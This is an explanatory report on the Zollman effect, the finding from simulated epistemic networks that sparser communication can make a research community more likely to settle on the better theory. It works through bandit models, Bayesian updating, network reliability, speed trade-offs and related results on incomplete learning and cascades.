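# The Zollman Effect: When Less Communication Helps a Research Community Find the Better Theory

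## What is the Zollman effect?

The Zollman effect is a result about simulated research communities. When two rival theories are hard to tell apart, a community is sometimes more likely to end up agreeing on the better one if its members see only some of one another's findings than if they see all of them. When everyone sees every finding, one unlucky run of early results can discourage all the researchers from testing the better theory at once, and nobody then collects the further evidence that would correct the mistake.

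The philosopher Kevin Zollman first reported the effect in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), and later writers named it after him. He was working on an old puzzle in the philosophy of science. If the scientists in a field are all sensible and have the same evidence, one would expect them all to back whichever theory looks best at the moment, so a theory that needs years of work before it looks good would never get that work. Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, had argued in 1990 that ambition helps, because a scientist who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to try a line that few others are pursuing. Zollman looked at communication instead, using simulated scientists who always work on the theory they think best and varying whose results each one sees.

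### The bandit problem

The simulations are based on a *bandit problem*, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines. Each pays out at random but at its own rate, which the gambler can learn only by playing that machine. Every pull on a poor machine costs money, but a gambler who settles too early on the machine that happened to pay first may spend the whole evening at the wrong one. Trying machines to learn about them is called *exploration*, and playing the one that looks best so far is called *exploitation*.

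A medical example is closer to what Zollman had in mind. Doctors have long used treatment A for a disease and know how often it works. Somebody proposes a new treatment, B, which might be better or worse. In the usual form of the model, everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B is slightly better, but no researcher can be sure of that.

Researchers learn about treatment B only when someone uses it. A researcher who works on treatment A may improve how doctors deliver it or reduce its side effects, but she does not find out whether B would have served her patients better. As long as at least one researcher keeps using B, new results can still reveal an early mistake about it. Once everyone stops, no new evidence about B arrives, and the community keeps whatever belief about B it held at that point.

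According to Zollman, the danger arises because researchers have to seek out their evidence and already understand A well. If either condition were absent, a community that had given up on B could still change its mind. Outcomes for B might keep arriving whatever researchers chose to do, for example from a hospital abroad that still used B, or work on A might happen to provide evidence about B.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

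A researcher's *credence* is her degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that B is better than A. Researchers in the model use B when their credence is above 0.5 and A when it is below. Modellers call such agents myopic because they never try the option that looks worse just to learn more about it.

When results come in, the researchers revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The rule is easiest to follow in odds. A credence of c corresponds to odds of c / (1 − c), so a credence of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a credence of 0.66 means odds of 0.66 / 0.34, or about 1.94. Then:

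new odds = old odds × P(result if B is better) / P(result if B is worse)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A result that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio below 1 counts against B, and lower ratios count more heavily. The credence equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. With several independent results, a researcher multiplies the odds by each ratio, in any order.

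The agents in the model learn from their colleagues' results but not from their colleagues' choices. A real scientist who saw a colleague give up on B might guess that the colleague had learned of evidence against it. Zollman's agents don't make this inference, which keeps the calculations manageable.

### Who sees whose results

An *epistemic network* represents a community as a set of points, one for each researcher, with lines joining some of them. Two researchers joined by a line see each other's results. They do not see the results of a neighbour's neighbour, although those results may change what the neighbour tries next.

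Three network shapes recur in this literature. In the *complete graph*, every researcher is linked to every other. In the *cycle*, the researchers form a ring, and each sees only the results of the two on either side. The *wheel* is a cycle in which one member is also linked to everyone else; the drawing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) puts that member in the middle, like a hub. *Density*, the share of possible links that exist, is a rough measure of how these networks differ. Among ten researchers there are 45 possible links. The complete graph has all 45 (density 1), the wheel has 17 (0.38) and the cycle has 10 (0.22).

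Modellers compare networks by running the same simulation many times on each. A network's *reliability* is the share of runs in which the community ends up agreeing on the better option, and the size of the Zollman effect is the reliability of the cycle minus that of the complete graph. In Zollman's simulations, the cycle was more reliable than the wheel, which was more reliable than the complete graph, though the sparser communities took longer to agree.

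### Four researchers and a lost treatment

Zollman opens his paper with an example small enough to work through by hand. Four medical researchers start with credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that the new treatment, B, is better than A. In the first round, the researchers at 0.51 and 0.66 use B, and the other two use A.

B is better, but both trials of it give mildly misleading results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if B is better and 0.6 if B is worse, so its likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3. The ratio for the two results together is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The researchers share their results, so all four multiply their odds that B is better by 4/9.

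| Starting credence | First treatment used | Odds before | Odds after both results | Credence after both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | A | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.49 | A | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | B | 1.04 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.66 | B | 1.94 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

Every credence is now below 0.5, so all four researchers use A in the second round. This produces no new evidence about B, and they therefore keep using A in every later round. The community has permanently abandoned the better treatment, although nobody reasoned badly. Each researcher considered all the available evidence and chose the treatment it favoured.

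This did not take extraordinary luck either. If B is better, the probability of two unfavourable results in the first round alone is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or about one in six. Suppose a favourable result counts for B exactly as strongly as an unfavourable one counts against it. If the two trials then split, one each way, the ratios cancel, all four researchers return to their starting credences, and they face the same risk in the next round.

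If the researcher at 0.66 had known only her own result, her odds would have fallen from 1.94 to 1.29, a credence of about 0.56. (Zollman's preprint has 0.5621, but the arithmetic gives 0.5641.) Because that is still above 0.5, she would have tested B again, with a better than even chance of a favourable result. The researcher at 0.51 would have given up anyway, because her own bad result lowers her credence to 0.41. So whether anyone keeps testing B depends on whether the first researcher has heard from one colleague.

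It also matters which links are missing. If the four researchers form a cycle with the two who try B opposite each other, neither sees the other's trial, and the researcher at 0.66 keeps trying B. If those two are adjacent, they see each other's trials. The researcher at 0.66 then drops to 0.46, as she does when everyone sees every trial, and B is abandoned. Only one of the three possible cycles keeps B in use here. A sparse network therefore makes it more likely that someone is insulated from discouraging results, but doesn't guarantee it in any particular case.

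Limited communication does harm when B is the worse treatment, because an optimist who has not heard her colleague's bad result will keep giving B to patients for longer than she should. Zollman notes, however, that when the familiar treatment is better, his simulated communities always settle on it, and the network affects only how quickly they do so.

If B is better, the missing link keeps both treatments in use for at least one more round. Zollman later gave the name *transient diversity* to the condition he thought a community needs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, researchers explore the rival theories in parallel for long enough that nobody abandons the best one prematurely, and then agree on it. The agreement is as necessary as the exploration, because a community that never stopped disagreeing about B would keep some patients on the worse treatment indefinitely.

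### What kind of claim this is

The numbers in the four-researcher case were picked to illustrate the point, and Zollman warns that "no general lesson can be drawn from this example". His general claim rests on simulations in which he drew the starting credences at random and ran each of the three networks 10,000 times at every size. These simulations are strong evidence about the model, but their implications for a real laboratory or field depend on how closely its researchers resemble the model's agents and how closely their problem resembles the choice between A and B.

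Zollman lists three assumptions that a critic might question. The first is that agents learn by observing payoffs, which he thinks is harmless because a payoff can stand for any experimental outcome. The second is that everybody already knows the success rate of one option. The third is that the uncertain option has one of a few possible success rates, all of which the agents know in advance. He concedes that the last two are "less innocuous", but reports that a model without them leads to similar conclusions. He also thinks that some real choices fit the model. Bala and Goyal, the economists from whom he took it, had compared it to African farmers deciding whether to replace a crop whose yield they know with a new seed whose yield they do not. Zollman adds the philosopher Larry Laudan's account of how scientists choose theories, in which they have a good estimate of what a long-established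 approach can do but little idea what a new one can do until somebody tries it.

Even in models, sparse communication helps only with a particular kind of problem. In his survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman separates situations in which people must seek out information from those in which it simply arrives. If somebody has already made a useful discovery and the only task is to spread the news, the fastest network is the complete graph. He concludes broadly that there is no simple relationship between a network's shape and the quality of the beliefs in it. When people do have to search, he finds that a diversity of approaches helps with difficult problems but hardly matters for easy ones, which individuals are likely to solve on their own.

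Researchers disagree about how much of the effect remains when the model's settings change. The sharpest criticism came from Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016). In *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, they reran this kind of simulation with other parameter values and found that the benefit of fewer links was not robust. They argue that only robust results from such models should guide real communities, and they call decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". In 2007, Zollman himself preferred a community with limited information only where accuracy matters more than speed, and only if the network does not split into separate groups. Where speed matters more, he preferred a better-connected community.

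## Why can people who share their results settle on the worse option for good?

Economists found this problem before philosophers of science did, and they first found it in someone working alone. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who picks from a fixed list of prices and learns about demand at a given price only by charging it. In general, even a seller who follows the best possible long-run policy is not certain to find out which price is best. Experiments cost money now and repay it later, so at some point another trial of a price that has sold badly is no longer worth the cost. If that price sold badly only through bad luck, the seller never finds out.

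Economists call this *incomplete learning*: the learner settles for good on the worse option, as Zollman's four researchers did. Rothschild's seller can do the same despite planning ahead and being willing to pay for information, so short-sightedness is not the cause, though it makes a learner settle sooner.

### One learner's chance of giving up

The researchers in Zollman's model are simpler than Rothschild's seller because they never run a trial just to learn from it. A short calculation from Bayes' rule puts an upper limit on how often one of them, working alone, will abandon the better option. The calculation was done for this report, using a standard technique from probability theory.

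Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time if it is better than A and 40% of the time if it is worse, and suppose it is in fact better. A researcher starts with a credence c above 0.5 that B is better. She uses B until her credence falls to 0.5, then switches to A and stays there. It helps to follow her odds *against* B, which start at (1 − c) / c. Each success multiplies these odds by 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.4, or 3/2. Since B really does succeed 60% of the time, the average multiplier is:

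0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1

So when B is better, the odds against it stay constant on average, whatever the success rates. Each result multiplies the odds by its probability if B is worse, divided by its probability if B is better. The average weights each multiplier by the result's probability if B is better, which cancels the denominator. This leaves the sum of the probabilities of all the results if B is worse, which is always 1.

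Now consider every possible history of her trials, and freeze her odds at the moment she gives up. The average of the odds across histories is still (1 − c) / c. In every history where she has given up, the odds against B are at least 1, and in all the others they are above zero. If she has given up in a fraction f of the histories, those histories alone contribute at least f to the average. Therefore:

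chance of wrongly giving up B ≤ (1 − c) / c

This holds after any number of trials, so it also limits the chance that she ever gives up. For these success rates, the exact chance is the lower success rate divided by the higher one, raised to the power of the number of surplus failures needed to bring her credence down to 0.5.

| Starting credence that B is better | Upper limit (1 − c) / c | Exact chance if B succeeds 60% of the time (40% if worse) | Exact chance if B succeeds 51% of the time (49% if worse) |
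|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.644 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.111 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

A researcher who is 90% sure that treatment B is better, and is right, still has roughly a one in ten chance of dropping it for good. This chance hardly depends on how much better B is. When the advantage is small, each result changes her belief less, so it takes a longer run of bad luck to discourage her, but long runs of bad luck are also more common.

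The same limit applies to a group that pools all its results, except that c is now the credence of its most optimistic member, who is the last to stop. If ten researchers each start at 0.9 and share everything, the chance that they all give up could be as high as one in nine. If they never communicated, the chance of all ten giving up independently would be at most (1/9)¹⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion. Somebody would almost certainly go on using B, but those who had given up would never hear about the results.

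### Bala and Goyal's neighbours

A network can sometimes combine the advantages of separation and contact. In *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal worked out when this happens. The paper circulated for several years before publication, and a working version, *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), already contains the full argument.

Their simplest example is the choice between A and B that Zollman adopted. The world is in one of two states. The new action succeeds with probability π, which is above one half, in the good state and with probability 1 − π in the bad one. The established action succeeds half the time in both states. Bala and Goyal call it *uninformative* because its results give no evidence about which state the world is in.

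The agents in Bala and Goyal's model behave as Zollman's do. They update on their neighbours' results but draw no conclusions from their neighbours' choices, so Bala and Goyal call them "bounded Bayesians". If the agents did draw such conclusions, each would have to make a complicated guess about what her neighbours' neighbours had seen.

A society is *connected* if, for any two members, a chain of observation leads from one to the other. Their first theorem is that, with probability 1, all agents in a connected society end up with the same expected payoff. To see why, suppose Ann observes Ben, and Ben keeps using the new action forever. Ann sees an endless series of its results, so she learns its true success rate, and she will not settle for anything she knows to be worse. In the long run she therefore does at least as well as Ben. Ben does at least as well as whoever he observes, and so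 on along a chain that leads back to Ann, so they must all do equally well.

When the two actions have different payoffs, everyone must therefore end up using the same one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this will be the better one, since a society in which everyone has abandoned the new action also has equal payoffs. The agents may still have different beliefs. Once they have all settled on the established action, one agent may give the new action a credence of 0.45 and another 0.1, and no further results will bring them closer together.

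A finite society always runs some risk of settling on the worse option for good. Bala and Goyal argue that some finite run of failures would discourage even the most optimistic agent, and that a finite number of people can all suffer such a run at once. This shows that the probability is above zero, but not how large it is.

### Why an infinite line learns

Bala and Goyal turned to societies with infinitely many members to guarantee that everyone settles on the better action. In their main illustration, the agents stand in an endless line, and each sees only her own results and those of her two immediate neighbours. If all of them initially lean towards the new action and it is better, the whole line ends up using it with probability 1.

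The proof relies on *locally independent* agents, Bala and Goyal's term for agents who observe no one in common. On the line, two agents three places apart are locally independent. If the new action succeeds 60% of the time, the chance that one person's failures never outnumber her successes is 1/3. If this is true of an agent and both of her neighbours, her credence never falls below its starting value, and she uses the new action forever. The chance of that is at least 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27.

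That chance is small, but a long line offers many separate opportunities for it to happen. A stretch of 300 people contains 100 agents who are locally independent of one another, and the probability that none of them is this lucky is (26/27)¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. This probability approaches zero as the line grows. If even one person never stops, the agreement theorem implies that everyone else will eventually get the same payoff as her.

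The general theorem puts the same reasoning into a formula. Suppose a connected society contains m locally independent agents who observe only a limited number of people and are optimistic enough about the truth. The probability that anyone ends up with a worse action is at most (1 − λ)^m, where λ is the minimum chance that such an agent persists. Bala and Goyal also simulated finite rings and found that the probability of failure fell roughly exponentially as the ring grew, consistent with the formula.

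The theorem holds only for suitable starting beliefs. If everyone begins by preferring the established action, nobody tries the new one, and even an infinite society learns nothing.

### The royal family

Bala and Goyal then added a few links to the line, so that everybody observes a "royal family" of five members as well as their own neighbours. Such links are common. Farmers watch the farm next door, but also a few large farms and research stations. In one of Bala and Goyal's own examples, researchers follow both their narrow speciality and the leading figures of the wider subject.

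Suppose again that the new action succeeds 60% of the time, and that everyone starts with a credence between 0.5 and about 0.69 that it is better. In the first round everybody tries it. The chance that all five royals fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they do, every other agent sees five failures from the royals and at most three successes from herself and her two neighbours. Three of the failures cancel the successes, and the remaining two multiply her odds that the new action is better by 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. Someone who started at 0.69 drops to just below 0.5, and everyone less optimistic drops further. Everybody abandons the new action after one round, so nobody ever gets another result from it.

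By that point the society has run infinitely many trials, and 60% of them succeeded. Anyone who could see them all would know which option was better. But each member sees at most eight, and five of those are the same for everyone. The links to the royals gave each agent more evidence, but they also led everyone to make the same mistake at once, so no lucky agent was left along the line to keep trying the better option. Bala and Goyal conclude that "more information links can make the society worse off".

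A society with a royal family can still learn. When Bala and Goyal simulated societies of 100 people with royal families of one to ten, the probability of incomplete learning was at most 0.2. Some changes also restore the guarantee of learning. If only the right-hand half of the infinite line watches the royals, the left-hand half still contains infinitely many independent optimists, and the whole society learns. The guarantee also returns if a single result can be arbitrarily strong evidence for the new action, because somebody will eventually have a first success strong enough to outweigh anything the royals report. Results that are only a success or a failure cannot do this, since each success multiplies the odds by the same fixed amount. Finally, the society learns if its members' starting beliefs are so varied that, whatever the truth is, somebody is already arbitrarily close to certain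 of it. Bala and Goyal remark that in this case one very confident agent does nearly all the learning.

Zollman started from these results but saw two difficulties in applying them to science. The guarantee depends on an infinite population, and any finite one can fail. The royal family example also both adds links and distributes them unequally, so it cannot show by itself which change causes the harm. He compared the cycle, the wheel and the complete graph to try to separate the two.

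### When people see choices but not results

Incomplete learning is easy to confuse with an *information cascade*, another well-known explanation of how sensible people can end up agreeing on a mistake. In a cascade, people see what others chose but not the evidence behind the choice. Two papers by economists introduced the idea in 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

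Zollman explains this with a bag of marbles in his 2025 survey. In a simpler version that shows the arithmetic, two-thirds of the marbles are one colour, either red or blue. People take turns drawing one marble privately, putting it back, and announcing which colour they think is in the majority. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they announce the colour they drew.

Suppose the first two people announce red. The third knows that both drew red, so even if she draws a blue marble, her evidence is two to one for red, and she announces red. Her announcement therefore reveals nothing about her draw, and everyone after her is in the same position. If the bag is mostly blue, the first two people both draw red with probability 1/9 and both draw blue with probability 4/9. In the remaining cases their draws cancel and the process starts again with the next two people. The line therefore ends up announcing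 the wrong colour one time in five, however long it is.

In a cascade, the evidence that would correct the mistake already exists. If the thousand people who have drawn marbles reported their draws instead of their conclusions, everyone would know the answer. In Bala and Goyal's model, people already report their results, but nobody has produced the results that would correct the mistake. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Bandit Social Learning* by considering a planner who knows all the private evidence. In a cascade she would only have to use that evidence, but in a bandit problem she would also have to make somebody gather more. Sharing evidence can therefore correct a cascade, but in a bandit problem it can help cause people to settle on the worse option.

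The two theories have one condition in common. Zollman notes that an infinite group in a cascade model eventually gets the answer right if there is some chance that a person will receive private evidence strong enough to outweigh any amount of social information. This resembles the condition about arbitrarily strong results that protects Bala and Goyal's society from its royal family.

Later work extended the theory of cascades from a single queue to networks. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, studied rational people who each act once after seeing the choices of some of those before them. When private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, people in almost any reasonable network learn the truth, so long as they keep observing someone who acted fairly recently. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) reused the royal family in a model of people who act repeatedly.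 They found that when private evidence has limited strength, a network with such a family can have equilibria in which the society never learns the truth. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) proves an upper limit on how fast people learn from one another's actions. The limit depends only on the quality of their private signals, so neither a larger network nor a better-designed one can raise it.

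### Leaving the experiment to someone else

A group may also experiment too little because its members think ahead and hope that others will do the experimenting. Bala and Goyal's model rules this out, because its agents always choose the option that looks best at the time.

An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, A succeeds half the time, and four doctors all have a credence of 0.45 that B is better. B's expected success rate is then 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.49, so trying it on one patient loses 0.01 expected successes. If the trial succeeds, a doctor who has seen it will prefer B for her next patient. Averaged over both possible results, this adds 0.005 expected successes for each later patient whose doctor knows the result. If every doctor has one more patient to treat, the trial gains the group 0.02 expected successes and loses 0.01,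 so someone should run it. But the doctor who runs it loses 0.01 on her first patient and gains only 0.005 on her next, so none of them does.

Now suppose that each doctor has three more patients. A trial is worth at least 0.015 to the doctor who runs it, so she would run it if she worked alone. But when the doctors share results, she would be better off if a colleague ran it, because she would get the same benefit without giving up the 0.01, so all four may wait for someone else to run the trial.

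Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed this kind of situation in 1999 under the name *strategic experimentation*. Their agents live indefinitely, see one another's actions and results, and choose between a safe option and a risky one. Economists call the temptation to wait for others to experiment *free-riding*. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing incentive, since an agent may experiment now in the hope that a good result will encourage others to do the same, which gives her more information later. In his survey, Zollman describes exploration as a kind of public good, because each person who tries what may be the worse option risks a poorer result while the whole group benefits. He concludes that individuals left to themselves may explore too little.

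Free-riding and incomplete learning can occur together, but they have different explanations. Zollman's four researchers were not waiting for others to test B, and they would have abandoned it even if each had been entirely unselfish about her own patients.

### Groups that always pick what looks best

Computer scientists have recently studied the same failure in a setting with no network. Banihashem and colleagues, motivated by customers who read online reviews, model people who arrive one at a time, see every earlier choice and its result, and choose once between two options with unknown success rates. A planner who controlled all the choices would face an ordinary bandit problem. If everyone instead picks the option with the better record, the group behaves like the *greedy algorithm*, which never tries an option just to learn more about it.

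Specialists had long believed that the greedy algorithm does badly, but according to Banihashem and colleagues there was no general proof. They supplied one that covers a wide range of behaviour. Their agents may be optimistic or pessimistic about either option, provided that their estimates stay within a band of uncertainty around the record so far. The chance that nearly all of them choose the worse option never falls below a minimum that depends on the width of the band, however many agents arrive. Losses therefore grow in proportion to the number of agents, whereas under a good bandit algorithm they grow only with the logarithm of that number. Pessimism does not help, but a small fraction of optimists greatly reduces the losses.

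They also argue that Bala and Goyal's positive result relies on strong assumptions about the agents' starting beliefs. Under those assumptions, they say, a greedy group would do well in their own model too. The infinite line's success may therefore depend as much on its members' starting beliefs as on the shape of the network.

Greedy groups can succeed when their members differ, according to work cited by Banihashem and colleagues. If customers have different needs, and those needs are visible, some will choose each option because it suits them, so results for both will keep arriving without anyone having to pick what seems worse for them. The proofs require strong assumptions, such as that payoffs depend linearly on those needs. A field whose researchers all want the same thing from a theory does not have this protection.

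A group can also abandon the better option when each person makes several choices and so benefits from her own experiments. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model where each person makes a fixed number of choices in a row, plans them in the best way for herself, and leaves the results for those who follow. Using either option carries a small penalty, so nobody experiments without a reason. In special cases, people still explore enough. If each option always gives the same payoff, and a person makes two choices and cares only about the better of the two results, the first person tries both and everyone after her knows the answer. But when results are random, the probability that the group abandons the better option is above zero, however many choices each person makes. People stop experimenting for their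 own benefit once the outlook for an option is poor enough, just as Rothschild's seller does.

These proofs assume that everyone sees the whole history, and Banihashem and colleagues call this assumption crucial. They write that what happens when people see only part of the history is an open question, even for people who choose only once.

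## How does Zollman's model show that sparser communication can help?

Zollman simulated groups of three to ten researchers to find out whether the harm in Bala and Goyal's "royal family" network came from the extra links or from their unequal distribution.

### The simulation step by step

Each run starts with a network and a world in which B is the better option, though the researchers don't know that. The program then works through these steps:

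1. Each researcher receives a starting credence at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Each researcher chooses B if her credence is above 0.5, and A otherwise.
3. Each researcher runs a batch of n trials of the option she chose.
4. Each researcher sees her own batch and the batches of everyone she is linked to.
5. Each researcher updates her credence by Bayes' rule on all the batches she has seen.
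6. If everyone now prefers A, the run ends in failure. If every credence is above 0.9999, it ends in success. Otherwise the program goes back to step 2.

Only batches of B have any effect in step 5. If a batch of B contains s successes, it multiplies the odds that B is better by:

((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2s − n)

Here ε is B's advantage over A. Each success multiplies the odds by the fraction in the outer brackets and each failure divides them by it, so the change in the odds depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures, 2s − n.

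According to Rosenstock and colleagues, the original settings were an edge of 0.001 and batches of 1,000 trials. B therefore succeeds 50.1% of the time, and the researchers in the model must distinguish this from 49.9%. In a batch of 1,000, that is a difference of two successes, while chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. A somewhat unlucky batch of 485 successes multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.89, which lowers a researcher's credence from 0.6 to 0.57. Because each batch is such weak evidence, a researcher needs a great many of them to be sure.

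Of the two stopping conditions in step 6, only failure is permanent. After success, a researcher at 0.9999 could still abandon B, but the chance of this is at most one in 9,999, by the limit derived in the previous section. All of Zollman's simulated communities eventually met one condition or the other.

### Three networks, then all the small ones

With three researchers, the cycle, the wheel and the complete graph are all the same triangle, so their results can differ only in larger groups. With ten researchers and the settings above, the group agrees on B in about 89% of runs on the complete graph and about 97% on the cycle, with the wheel in between.

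The wheel is a finite version of the royal family, with a single royal. Linking everybody to everybody gives all the members the same number of links, but in the simulations it produced worse results than the wheel. Zollman concluded that the harm comes from the number of links rather than from the privileged position of the person in the middle.

Three networks are weak evidence for a general claim, and two of these are extreme cases. Zollman therefore tested every connected network of three to six members, again with 10,000 runs of each. There are 112 such networks with six members, counting networks of the same shape once. He ran a regression on the six-member networks to see which properties predicted success. Density was the best predictor among the common measures, and denser networks did worse.

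Only one other measure, the *clustering coefficient*, significantly improved the prediction. It measures how often a researcher's neighbours are also linked to each other. More clustered networks were less reliable, as we would expect if overlapping evidence is the problem. When Ann's two neighbours are linked, they learn of each other's unlucky results as well as hers, so all three are likely to give up on the better theory together. Differences in how many links each member had were not correlated with success, which supports the conclusion Zollman drew from the wheel.

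In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would split the network into two separate groups. Of the five fastest networks, two were complete graphs, and the other three were missing one, two and three links.

### The cost in time

A network that limits the spread of misleading results also limits the spread of accurate ones. Zollman measured speed as the average number of rounds a community took to succeed, counting only the runs that succeeded. On this measure, the ranking of the three networks was reversed. Larger complete graphs were faster than smaller ones, while cycles and wheels became slower as they grew.

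An average batch of 1,000 trials of B contains 501 successes and 499 failures, which multiplies the odds that B is better by only 1.008. Raising a credence from 0.5 to 0.9999 therefore takes about 1,150 average batches. In a complete graph of 100 researchers who all use B, everyone sees 100 batches a round and reaches 0.9999 in about 12 rounds. The actual number is higher because about half the researchers begin with A and the most pessimistic start far below 0.5. In the simulations of Rosenstock and colleagues, 100 fully connected researchers took 20 rounds on average.

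In a cycle, each researcher sees at most three batches a round, so even if everybody used B from the start, she would need about 380 rounds. Many researchers have to wait much longer. If Ann and both her neighbours have given up on B, she learns nothing more about it until one of them takes it up again, so favourable results have to spread round the ring from neighbour to neighbour. Rosenstock and colleagues found that a cycle of 100 took 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as long as the complete graph, but it succeeded in all of their runs, compared with 99.12% for the complete graph.

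Among the six-member networks, success rates were between 80% and 90%, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Zollman notes that slightly more reliable networks sometimes took much longer to succeed.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends partly on how long the community will go on using its choice. Suppose a cycle of ten takes 1,000 rounds longer than a complete graph of ten, and half of the trials in those rounds go to A, the worse treatment. The delay is then as bad as 500 rounds in which everybody uses A. But the complete graph is eight percentage points more likely to use A forever, which is as bad, on average, as 0.08 such rounds for every round that passes. The cycle therefore does better overall after about 6,250 rounds. For 100 researchers, the figure is about 111,000 rounds, because the complete graph fails so rarely and the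 cycle is so slow.

These figures probably overstate the cycle's delay, since researchers normally all use B well before they are all 99.99% sure of it. But each round represents 1,000 patients per doctor. Taken literally, 6,250 rounds would require more than six million patients for each of the ten doctors, and the better treatment yields only one extra success per thousand patients. In his 2025 survey, Zollman describes the delay as a serious drawback of most social methods of preserving diversity.

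### Why the complete graph fails as often as it does

The limit from the previous section also leads to a formula for how often a fully connected community abandons the better option. This is the report's own calculation, not Zollman's.

In a complete graph, each result multiplies everybody's odds by the same factor, so the community abandons B exactly when its most optimistic member does.

If her starting credence m is below 0.5, nobody ever tries B and the community is certain to fail. If m is above 0.5, the chance that she gives up on B is at most (1 − m)/m, and it is very close to that bound when each batch changes her belief only a little, as it does here.

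It remains to average over the possible values of m. All N starting credences fall below a given value m with probability m^N, so the probability density of the highest one is N × m^(N−1). This gives:

chance of failure = (1/2)^N + ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of [(1 − m)/m] × N × m^(N−1) dm

The first term covers the communities in which nobody starts above 0.5. The integral works out as N/(N − 1) × (1 − 2^−(N−1)) − (1 − 2^−N). Adding the two terms and simplifying leaves:

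**chance of failure = (1 − 2^−(N−1)) / (N − 1)**

For more than a handful of researchers, this is roughly 1/(N − 1).

| Researchers in the complete graph | Chance of failure (formula) | Success rate (formula) | Success rate in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 | 62.5% | A little above 60% |
| 6 | 0.194 | 80.6% | Between 80% and 90% for all six-member networks |
| 10 | 0.111 | 88.9% | About 89% |
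| 100 | 0.010 | 99.0% | 99.12% |

The first two simulated figures come from Zollman's charts and the last from Rosenstock and colleagues. The formula places the six-member complete graph near the bottom of the range for networks of its size, which is consistent with the densest networks being the least reliable.

For 100 researchers, the formula slightly overestimates the failure rate, as expected. It assumes that the last researcher stops when her credence is exactly 0.5, but a real batch of results can push it lower, so that her odds against B are above 1 when she gives up. Those odds, averaged over all possible histories, must still equal their starting value, so she can give up in fewer of them. The gap is also small enough to be chance, because a failure rate of about 1% measured over 10,000 runs is uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points.

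The formula suggests that larger groups do better mainly because they are more likely to include a very optimistic researcher. Among 100 researchers with random starting credences, the most optimistic begins at about 0.99 on average, so it takes an extremely long run of bad results to discourage her. Rosenstock and colleagues give a different reason, that members of a large network collect so much information from their colleagues that they are seldom misled. But at these settings the formula fits without including the batch size or the edge, and N enters only through the credence of the most optimistic member. The amount of evidence matters more when each round's results are strong enough to move beliefs a long way at once, and the Zollman effect then shrinks.

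Adding people is therefore one way to protect a fully connected community. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare the effects of density, community size, strength of prior beliefs, learning methods and weak ties. They conclude that reducing connectivity is only one way to avoid settling on a bad theory too early.

### What separate evidence adds

Zollman compared 100 runs of the complete six-member network with the most reliable six-member network, which was sparse, and found that the sparse network had more of what he called "inertia". When researchers using B got worse results than expected, about four times as many people changed options in the complete network as in the sparse one.

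The second difference appeared when only one researcher was still using B. She was almost three times as likely to give up B in the next round in the complete network as in the other network. She is the only person producing evidence about B in either network, so a difference in the new evidence cannot explain this. Zollman infers that her credence was already closer to 0.5 in the complete network before the round began. A hundred runs is a small sample for this paper, but the difference is large and there is a clear reason to expect it.

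Shared evidence limits how far one researcher's opinion can differ from another's. Suppose the two most optimistic members of a complete graph start at 0.86 and 0.71, which are typical values for a group of six. Their odds are about 6 and 2.5, a ratio of 2.4, and this ratio never changes because every result multiplies both odds by the same factor. When the second researcher gives up on B, her odds are below 1, so the first researcher's odds are below 2.4. The first researcher's credence therefore stays between 0.5 and about 0.71 while she is the last one using B. In a sparse network, the last researcher using B may never have seen the results that discouraged the others, so her credence may still be 0.86 or higher.

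At the opposite extreme from the complete graph, ten researchers work alone and never communicate. On average, half of them start below 0.5 and never try B. By the same reasoning as before, about 39% of the rest will give it up at some point, so a researcher working alone has about a 69% chance of ending up with A. But the chance that all ten do so is 0.693¹⁰, or about 2.6%. In the other 97.4% of cases, at least one of the ten stays with B forever. This is much better than the complete graph's 89% and close to the cycle's 97%.

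The isolated researchers still fail as a community. On average only three of the ten end up using B, and all ten do so only about once in 135,000 attempts. The cycle keeps B in use almost as well as complete isolation would, and researchers who still favor B can use its links to persuade the others to return to it.

Larger separate groups can also end up in permanent disagreement. If two laboratories of five researchers each share everything internally but never communicate with each other, the formula gives each laboratory a 23% chance of abandoning B. Both abandon it only 5.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% for a single group of ten who share everything. But 36% of the time, one laboratory settles permanently on B and the other on A.

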